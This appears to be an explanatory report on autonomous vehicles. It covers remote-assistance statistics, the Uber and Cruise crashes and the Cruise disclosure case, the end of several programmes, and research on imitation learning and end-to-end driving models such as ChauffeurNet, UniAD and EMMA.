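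Hard braking leaves less room for judgement because the car's instruments can measure it. A reduction of 3 metres per second is about 7 mph, and 5 metres per second squared is about half the acceleration of gravity. Braking at that rate for half a second would cut the speed by only 2.5 metres per second, so the car has to brake harder or for longer before the event counts.

Hard braking is sometimes correct, as when a child runs into the road, so companies must also report what the system detected, how far away it was and how fast the car was closing on it. The options for what it detected include "no recognized object", which would help identify cars that brake for nothing. The 35 mph threshold leaves out slower streets, including many where children are most likely to run out.

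Immobilisations had become common before the state began counting them. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew of them only from social media and news reports. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company was on hold for 53 minutes. Many such stops might still not count, because the definition includes only those where someone has to retrieve or drive the car, and a car can block a junction for several minutes and then set off by itself.

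### Help from a distance

Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can take over, leaving only remote assistance. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services separately from the DMV, collects figures on remote assistance. Hubbard reported that Waymo's cars stopped for help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

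This remote-assistance rate is over 90 times the disengagement rate of Waymo's test cars in 2025, which was about 0.05 per 1,000 miles. The two rates count different events, so the gap doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive worse without a driver aboard. A disengagement means that a person took control, often of a moving car and sometimes just before a crash. In a remote-assistance stop, the car has detected that it needs help and is waiting for an answer. A mistake that the car doesn't detect may cause a crash without appearing in the remote-assistance figures.

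A lower count of requests for help is not always better. A company could reduce it by having its cars proceed without help more often in uncertain situations, which might be more dangerous. The count is more useful for estimating costs than for judging safety. Waymo's cars needed help about four times per 100 rides, and the number of stops grew with the miles they drove, with or without a passenger.

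Cruise disclosed in late 2023 that its cars used remote assistance every few miles. It was counting sessions, which a car could open before it was clear that it needed help, sometimes without stopping. Waymo counted only stops, and its figure was one in 206 miles. Cruise's cars may well have needed more help than Waymo's, but the difference can't be worked out from these two figures.

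## Crashes and closures, 2018 to 2024

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber left the field in 2020. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and 14 months later Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis. Apple and Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, also gave up, though neither had a comparable crash.

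### Uber's crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 45 mph. The car, a modified Volvo XC90 with one safety driver aboard, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

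| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path crossing the car's |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and driving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
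| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | – | The safety driver turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movements and treated her as a new object with no known speed or direction. If a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would follow a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never combined her successive positions into a single path, although they ran steadily across the road towards the car's lane.

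It might have done so if it had classified her as a pedestrian. Even then, by default it predicted that pedestrians would cross only near crosswalks, and it could predict a crossing elsewhere only after tracking someone consistently for a while. This was a serious omission, because Uber's safety drivers often met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for it. Uber's cars had driven this loop about 50,000 times.

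Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay before braking because they worried about false alarms. Whenever avoiding a crash would take very hard braking, the software waited to check the hazard and give the safety driver time to act, but it did not alert the driver when the wait began. If the crash was still coming a second later, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the crash, not if it would just make it less severe.

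The delay probably mattered less than it seems, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. When the software detected the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If the car had started braking at once within the software's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The software would have had to predict Herzberg's path earlier to avoid the crash comfortably.

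The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a reputation to protect, but a British laboratory's track test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

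### The person at the wheel, and her employer

All of this left the safety driver as the main protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

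Uber had made this kind of failure more likely by halving the crew in each car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road and another took notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person could have spotted Herzberg, and would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television.

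Uber also had a camera pointed at the safety driver but rarely checked the recordings. In occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones and fired nine of them. Those violations should have prompted regular checks, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash, although she had driven the route 73 times in automated mode.

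Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing with a person aboard, so no outside expert had to review Uber's precautions either.

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and said Uber's poor safety culture had led to several contributing failures. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which the methamphetamine in her blood may have affected. Putting the driver's inattention first is defensible, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. But Uber had good reason to expect inattention, because Google had learned five years earlier that people stop watching a car that usually drives well.

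Herzberg was one of 36,560 people killed on American roads in 2018, according to later NTSB testimony to the Senate. A single death is weak evidence about the average safety of Uber's cars. If the fleet had driven 3 million miles, one death would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 540,000 miles to one per 118 million (a 95 percent interval), which includes the human average of one per 84 million. The sequence of events is much stronger evidence, because it showed that the software couldn't reliably predict the path of an ordinary pedestrian crossing a road and was nowhere near ready to drive without a human.

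Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had two people in each car, a system that monitored the driver's attention, and software that kept an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the impact, although this was to be expected because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. In November 2019, Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

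### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

The Cruise crash began with a human driver. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one. A Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and its driver later fled. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent's timings are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

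| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins an immediate stop |
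| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Cruise said in a statement that the first collision was unavoidable. Exponent wrote more cautiously that the car might not have been able to avoid it even by reacting when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but its own braking calculation suggests that the car could have. To stop in time, the car had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline. A human driver would typically need two to three seconds to react to something so unexpected at night, so most people would probably have hit her too. A computer can react faster, but Cruise's software did not consider that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide, even though the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision.

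The worse failure came after the collision, when the car misjudged where it had been hit. It used tracking data from just before the impact, when the woman was lying on the ground and the relevant lidars could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision of this kind.

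The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either the collision report or the map had been right. It reached 7.7 mph, then stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, not because it had detected a person underneath.

Remote assistance was of little use because the sequence lasted nine seconds. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening, although one of them described bumps that "you could see and hear", according to notes from an internal interview.

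Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an event so rare that engineers might not plan for it. That fairly describes the first few seconds, but a driver doesn't need experience of this exact accident to know to stop and look after hitting someone. Exponent noted that an alert human would have been aware of the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The crash therefore exposed a general weakness in the car's design, which allowed it to move after some collisions even when it had not located the person.

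A single crash gives almost no information about how often Cruise's cars injured pedestrians. The company said it was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one injury, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees learned of it before the company briefed regulators that day. Senior managers still decided not to correct their public account, and press staff continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. The managers were preoccupied with correcting the many early news stories that had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first impact.

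A company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", according to notes from a preparatory meeting. But Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and answer any questions in the meetings with NHTSA and the California DMV. According to Quinn Emanuel, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The DMV maintained that the video it was shown ended at the first stop.

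Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, which suggests it did not plan to hide the dragging from the agency. But its one-day and ten-day written reports omitted the dragging, although the rules called for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise added those details to its 30-day report after General Motors urged it to.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. That conclusion deserves limited weight because the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

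The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 cars to change their response to collisions, and cut 24 percent of its staff. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that the chief executive and other senior managers resigned. Cruise offered California's utilities regulator $75,000 to settle a case that could have brought a fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise and the regulator settled for $112,500, and Cruise separately agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.

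The suspension was only partly the self-inflicted wound that Quinn Emanuel called it. Better disclosure might have saved the permit, but it would not have fixed the software in 950 cars, which could drive off with a person underneath. The loss of trust and the months without a driverless service hurt the company far more than the fines, which were trivial for a company owned by General Motors.

### Four programmes end

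| Programme | End | Money | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Sold to Aurora, another developer, in a deal announced in December 2020 | Uber spent $457 million on research in this and related programmes in 2018 alone | Uber was cutting costs to reach profitability |
| Argo AI | Closed in October 2022 | Ford wrote off $2.7 billion | Ford said profitable self-driving at scale was far off, and that Argo could not attract new investors |
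| Apple's car project | Cancelled in February 2024 | Reportedly more than $10 billion | Apple gave no public explanation; it moved many of the staff to generative AI |
| Cruise's robotaxis | General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024 | More than $10 billion from General Motors | General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition |

Uber had trouble with both technology and money. Twenty months after the crash, its self-driving cars were still on that one-mile loop, and in 2020 the pandemic left its ordinary taxis with few passengers. Uber gave Aurora its self-driving unit and $400 million in return for about a quarter of Aurora. Uber could also offer its customers other companies' robotaxis, so it did not need to develop its own.

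Argo's closure is better evidence of impatience. Earlier in 2022, Argo had begun carrying its own employees in cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin. This was technical progress, though far short of what Ford had promised for 2021. Ford decided to spend the money instead on driver assistance, which it could sell in its own cars within a few years. General Motors made a similar choice two years later and moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance.

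Cruise had got further than Argo, and its technology worked well enough to carry paying passengers without safety drivers. But its cars were not reliable enough for the company to expand as fast as it planned, and the crash made further delay very expensive. General Motors had to choose between paying for several more years of losses and stopping.

Apple's case shows that money was not enough. Apple was even more profitable than Alphabet, Waymo's parent, and could have funded its car project indefinitely. But its test cars had frequent disengagements in 2023, which fits reports that Apple had scaled its plans back to driver assistance before it cancelled the car.

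### Why Waymo could continue

Waymo had money and a working service. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $74 billion in 2023, compared with about $10 billion for General Motors, so Alphabet could bear the same annual loss far more easily. Waymo also raised $2.25 billion in March 2020, in its first funding round open to outsiders, and another $2.5 billion in 2021. By then it had a public driverless service near Phoenix, which made it easier to argue to investors that more spending would lead to a business.

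Waymo had less reason than the carmakers to switch to driver assistance. Google had dropped its freeway product years earlier, and Waymo had no cars of its own to sell. It would also have had to abandon most of what it had built for robotaxis.

Waymo also had no crash that led regulators to take away its permits. Its slow expansion probably helped, because adding streets and cars gradually gave it more time to find faults before they hurt someone. Luck may have helped too. The Nissan could have thrown the woman in front of a Waymo car, and nobody can tell from the public evidence what that car would have done. In October 2024, less than two months before General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, Alphabet and other investors put another $5.6 billion into Waymo.

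## Early attempts to learn driving from examples, 1989 to 2019

Uber's software assumed by default that pedestrians cross a road only near crosswalks. Engineers can't write down every such assumption correctly, so since the 1980s some researchers have tried to make programs that learn to drive from examples. Training a system to copy recorded human driving is called imitation learning. Its most ambitious form produces an end-to-end system, which is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. A modular system such as Boss's has separately built stages instead.

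### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau, who later crossed America in Navlab 5, built one of the first end-to-end systems at Carnegie Mellon. His 1989 paper *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarse laser image of distances, and a number indicating whether the road had just looked lighter or darker than the ground beside it. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 outputs, each representing a steering curve between sharp left and sharp right. The van followed the curve with the strongest output.

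Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead. Training took half an hour. The network then steered the van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second, slower than walking. Conventional software from the same university drove the path twice as fast, but its programmers had needed many months to make it work that well. At a fork, the network could favour both branches at once and steer back and forth between them.

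The artificial pictures were a poor substitute for real roads. A network trained only on gentle bends steered badly at a sharp one. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore trained the network on a person's driving. The person drove at about 4 mph for five minutes while the network adjusted itself to match the steering. It could then steer along new stretches of the same kind of road at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed. VisionBib's *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*, an annotated bibliography, records that ALVINN later ran on highways in light traffic at 55 mph.

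A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contained almost no examples of steering back to it. To supply them, Pomerleau used software to shift every camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering for each shifted view.

### Nvidia's network

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia revived the idea of learning driving from examples in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), with far more data and computing power than earlier attempts.

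| | ALVINN, 1989 | ALVINN, taught by a driver | Nvidia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input while driving | Camera, laser distances, road brightness | Camera | One front camera |
| Output | One of 45 curves | A direction read from 30 units | One steering number |
| Adjustable numbers | About 37,000 | About 5,000 | About 250,000 |
| Training data | 1,200 artificial images | About five minutes of driving | Selected from 72 hours of driving |

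The network gave its steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A straight road has an infinite radius, which a network can't output, but its 1/r is zero. The value is negative for left turns and positive for right turns, so a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02. The car's ordinary adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the main one, recorded what the main camera would have seen if the car had drifted. Software produced more shifted and rotated views, and the team paired each with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that a small test robot kept wandering off a bicycle path after a few tens of metres until the team added rotated images. Without them, the network had learned to recover from being off-centre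 but not from pointing the wrong way.

The researchers did not label roads for the network, which learned to detect their edges with steering as its only training signal. When they showed it an unpaved track, its early layers picked out the track's edges.

Nvidia reported its results as a percentage of autonomy. In simulation, software altered recorded video to show the view from wherever the network's steering would have taken the car, and counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane's centre. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds:

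autonomy = (1 − 6n / t) × 100

Here n is the number of interventions and t is the length of the test in seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90 percent. On real roads, the team measured the share of time that the car steered itself, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another. It was about 98 percent on a typical drive in New Jersey.

At six seconds per intervention, 98 percent autonomy means that a person has to step in every five minutes. Navlab 5 achieved almost exactly the same percentage in 1995, measured by distance rather than time. The Nvidia car drove 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway with no intervention, but according to the 2020 account, the early system averaged about 10 kilometres between failures on that road. A car with that average would complete 10 miles without a failure about one time in five.

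### Why small errors grow

If a network steers slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the car off-centre. Such images are rare in recordings of good driving, so the network is more likely to make another error, which takes the car into a position that is even rarer in the recordings. Ordinary image recognition doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect what the next one shows.

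Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the network disagrees with the human in the situations that the human's own driving produces. Then

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

There are about Tε errors to expect, and in the worst case each one spoils up to T decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that costs really do grow this fast in some problems. They also give a better bound for a network whose error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches by itself:

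extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the human drives from then on. It is small if a person could quickly correct the mistake. If a single error can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

For example, suppose a car makes ten steering decisions a second and gets a penalty of 1 for each decision it makes outside its lane. The human never leaves the lane, but the network, while in the lane, has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of leaving it at each decision. The table compares a network that never returns to the lane with one that always returns within a second, so that u is 10.

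| Length of drive | Decisions | Expected time outside the lane, no recovery | Expected time outside the lane, quick recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 1.8 seconds | At most 0.06 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 6.9 seconds | At most 0.12 seconds |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 44 minutes | At most 3.6 seconds |

If a network does not recover after leaving the lane, doubling the drive from one minute to two nearly quadruples the time the car spends outside it. The growth slows on long drives because the car has usually left the lane already. Real networks do better than this worst case, since a car that drifts a little often drifts back. The two imaginary networks are equally likely to leave the lane at each decision made inside it, and differ only in what happens afterward. A developer may therefore gain more from teaching a network to recover than from making it copy good driving slightly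 more exactly.

### Ways to teach recovery

Shifted camera views are the easiest remedy, and they work well for keeping a car in its lane, but they can't show how a near-collision would unfold. Nvidia's software also distorted lamp posts, trees and other cars when it shifted an image, because it treated the world as flat.

In 2019 Nvidia found that its networks were scoring better and better in simulation while driving less steadily on the road. The team got a clue when networks trained only to stay in a lane performed perfect lane changes in the simulator. The simulator shifted images by the same method used for the training data, and the resulting distortions revealed where the human driver had been. The networks had learned to follow these distortions instead of the road. Bojarski and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training on the lane's centre, as marked by human labellers, instead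 of the path the driver took.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a more general remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. A human drives, and the network learns to copy the recording.
2. The network drives, and software records the situations it gets into.
3. The human supplies the right action for each of those situations.
4. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new network and return to step 2.

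The researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that a kart can fall off. Plain imitation did not improve as the expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the program had no example of what to do when already touching one.

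In a racing game, a kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle, so a half-trained network can make its own mistakes without hurting anyone. On a public road those mistakes could endanger other people, so researchers looked for ways to create artificial examples of them instead.

### ChauffeurNet

Waymo's ChauffeurNet of 2018, which drove a minivan on a private test track, was the decade's most thorough attempt to learn driving from examples. Bansal and colleagues made the problem easier by leaving perception to other software. The network received simple top-down drawings of an area 80 metres square, which showed the road map, traffic lights, speed limit, intended route, other road users as boxes, and the car's own recent positions. It produced ten points for the car to follow over the next two seconds, and a separate controller turned them into steering and acceleration.

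The training data contained about 26 million examples, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 30 million. Copying them was enough to handle stop signs and red lights and to follow a lane, but not to pass a parked car on a narrow street.

Simplified drawings are much easier to alter than camera images. The researchers moved the car at the midpoint of recorded paths by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these altered paths ran into other cars or off the road. The researchers also added losses, which are penalties to be minimised in training, for leaving the road and for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another road user. The original recordings contained no collisions, so these penalties would have had little effect without the altered paths.

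The team then tested five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering after a push off course |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | Hit it about half the time, and sometimes got stuck behind it | Never |
| With altered paths | Hit it about half the time | Half the time |
| With altered paths and added losses | Hit it about half the time | Half the time |
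| The same, with half the weight on copying | Hit it about half the time | Every time |
| The same losses, with copying switched off for a random half of the examples | Hit it 10 percent of the time | Every time |

The altered paths taught the network to recover at low speeds. The added losses barely improved results on these two tests until the researchers also reduced the weight on copying. Behind a slow car, the final version twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road, and the version with half the weight on copying did better. In some variations of the parked-car test, the car started so fast that even a good driver might have crashed, so the 10 percent figure is useful only for comparing versions.

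Bansal and colleagues also found that open-loop tests, which compare a network's output with a recording, were a misleading measure of progress. The version trained only to copy made smaller errors than the final version in these tests, but it performed far worse in closed-loop tests, where the network's actions change what happens next.

### Causal confusion

A network can also copy a driver accurately for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera that can see both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and ignores pedestrians. When the network is driving, no human brakes to turn the light on, so the car doesn't stop. Covering the dashboard would make the car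 drive better, even though the network would have less information.

The same thing happens without a light if the network receives the car's recent motion, because a car that has been slowing down usually keeps slowing down. Bansal and colleagues warned that a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if it was already decelerating, and would then never stop when driving on its own. To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of the training examples. When they deleted stop signs from the drawings, the final network no longer stopped, which confirmed that it was responding to the signs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem.

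De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them. In a realistic video game, however, it drove only about half as far and had more than twice as many interventions. It also averaged nearly twice as many collisions, though the number varied a lot between runs.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that networks trained to imitate driving in a simulator had trouble setting off again after stopping. A car standing at a red light nearly always stays still in the next instant, so the networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The researchers reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which pushed it to use visual clues such as the traffic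 light.

More data doesn't necessarily help. Codevilla and colleagues found that adding training data sometimes worsened performance in an unfamiliar town, which they attributed to rare events being outnumbered by repetitive, ordinary driving. That may be only part of the explanation, because Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced a similar but small drop with simulated robot arms, using large and small datasets drawn from the same source. Causal confusion has also persisted beyond the decade. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls such failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

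### Why companies kept hand-built planning

Nvidia's researchers had a good argument against modular systems. When engineers decide what each stage passes to the next, they may leave out something important, as Boss's designers did. In simulation, Codevilla and colleagues' network outperformed the modular systems they compared it with. But none of these systems could handle dense traffic reliably, and the network's results varied a good deal with the random starting point of training.

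Waymo already had a working planner, and it called the bar for a fully learned replacement "incredibly high". It saw more immediate uses for parts of ChauffeurNet, either inside the existing planner or as realistic road users in simulation. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes modular systems in which deep learning only interpreted the scene, but by 2018 Waymo also used some learning in its planner.

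Hand-built planning was also easier to repair, as Boss's team had found. An error in a network's training data may only make it drive slightly worse, with no sign of the cause, and Bojarski and colleagues accepted that they had to give up detailed explanations to get high performance. They had seen how sensitive a network could be to changes in its surroundings while preparing a demonstration in Las Vegas for January 2017. They trained the car on the course in the rain, and it drove worse when the sun came out. After the organisers changed the fences and banners, it failed to stay in its lane until the team retrained it.

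The most important reason was reliability. By mid-2020 Nvidia's system, which used a single camera and no lidar or map, could follow a highway for an average of about 500 kilometres (310 miles) before a person had to take over. This was a 50-fold improvement in about four years, but the figure excluded places where highways split or merge. Waymo's test cars, which had both lidar and maps, averaged nearly 100 times that distance between disengagements in 2020. The two figures cover different events on different roads, but the gap was so large that Waymo had little reason to start again. Nvidia itself recommended using its network as one component of a car that also had other sensors and maps.

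## End-to-end driving systems, 2021 to 2026

In 2020 Waymo had little reason to replace its planner with a network that learned to drive from examples. By December 2025 its driverless cars were running on a model trained end to end, and Tesla had already replaced its hand-written driving rules with a neural network. Nebot and Berrio Perez write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) that end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular software by 2024 or 2025. Driverless taxis were spreading to more cities at about that time, but the timing alone does not show that the new software ended the delay.

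### Three designs

| Design | What the stages pass to each other | How developers train it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Records with fields that engineers chose, such as position, size and speed | One module at a time, if at all | Boss (2007) |
| Modules trained together | Lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns | All at once, to produce a good path | UniAD (2023) |
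| One large model | Nothing that engineers defined in advance | As a whole | EMMA (2024), Wayve, Tesla from version 12 (2024) |

Wayve and Tesla are in the last row because of how the companies describe their own systems.

To train modules together, developers need to know how each adjustable number in the system affects the final path. Let w be a number in the perception module, f the information that this module passes on, p the planned path, and E the path's error compared with a human driver's. The chain rule of calculus gives

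∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂p × ∂p/∂f × ∂f/∂w

Training software calculates this for every number and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For this to work, modules trained together have to exchange quantities that vary smoothly. A hard rule between them, such as "report a pedestrian only if confidence is above 50 percent", breaks the method. Raising the confidence from 40 to 41 percent then changes nothing that the planner receives, so the last term is zero and the perception module learns nothing from a bad path.

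*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD, an end-to-end driving system that uses only cameras. Its modules track road users, map the lanes, forecast each road user's movements, predict which patches of ground they will occupy, and plan a path. The modules pass information to each other mainly through "queries", lists of numbers that each represent something like a pedestrian or a lane. The team trained the tracking and mapping modules first, then all the modules together.

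Hu and colleagues compared several versions on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives:

| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All the tasks, in separate branches | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Tracking, mapping and movement forecasts feed the planner | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| The same, plus forecasts of occupied ground | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

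The planner alone is the purest end-to-end system in the table, and it had nearly twice the collision rate of the full version, so the intermediate tasks were worth keeping. The table has no version with the same modules trained separately, so it doesn't show how much the joint training helped. *UniTeD* (2026) compares separate and joint perception and planning in a newer system. The joint version scored 2.8 points higher on a 100-point scale for safety, progress and comfort, a useful but modest gain.

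### A pedestrian at the kerb

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, went further. Their research model at Waymo is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model for text and images, with extra training on driving. Taken together, the paper's examples describe a sunny four-lane street with parked cars on both sides, where a pedestrian is standing on the pavement. EMMA handles such a scene as follows:

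1. It receives video from cameras all around the car, a navigation instruction such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions written out as text.
2. It describes the weather, the road and the car's lane.
3. It lists the road users that matter, with coordinates. The pedestrian is about 9 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side.
4. It describes what they are doing. The pedestrian is "looking toward the road, and maybe preparing to cross the street".
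5. It picks one of 12 types of decision, in this case to keep its current low speed.
6. It writes the car's future positions as pairs of numbers, which other software turns into steering and acceleration.

In older systems, the planner typically received a standing pedestrian as a labelled box with a position, a size and a speed of zero. The camera image showed where the person was looking, but the perception module discarded that information. A prediction module that received only the box couldn't distinguish someone about to step into the road from someone waiting for a friend.

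Engineers could add a field for gaze, but they would then need more for a raised hand, a pushchair half off the kerb, or a ball rolling out between parked cars. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that engineers can't write a complete list of what a good driver needs to know. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a similar reason for abandoning modular software. He said it was much easier to debug but made human values hard to write down.

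EMMA's written explanations may not be a reliable record of how the model produced its path. Hwang and colleagues found that the model performed about equally well whether it wrote the explanation before or after the path, and an explanation written afterward can't have guided the path. The explanations in the training data came partly from existing perception and prediction software, so EMMA's development still depended on the older design.

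Waymo did not use EMMA to drive its taxis. The model could not use lidar or radar, needed more computing power than conventional models, and was expensive to test in simulation. Dolgov said a single large model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

### Why good scores can mislead

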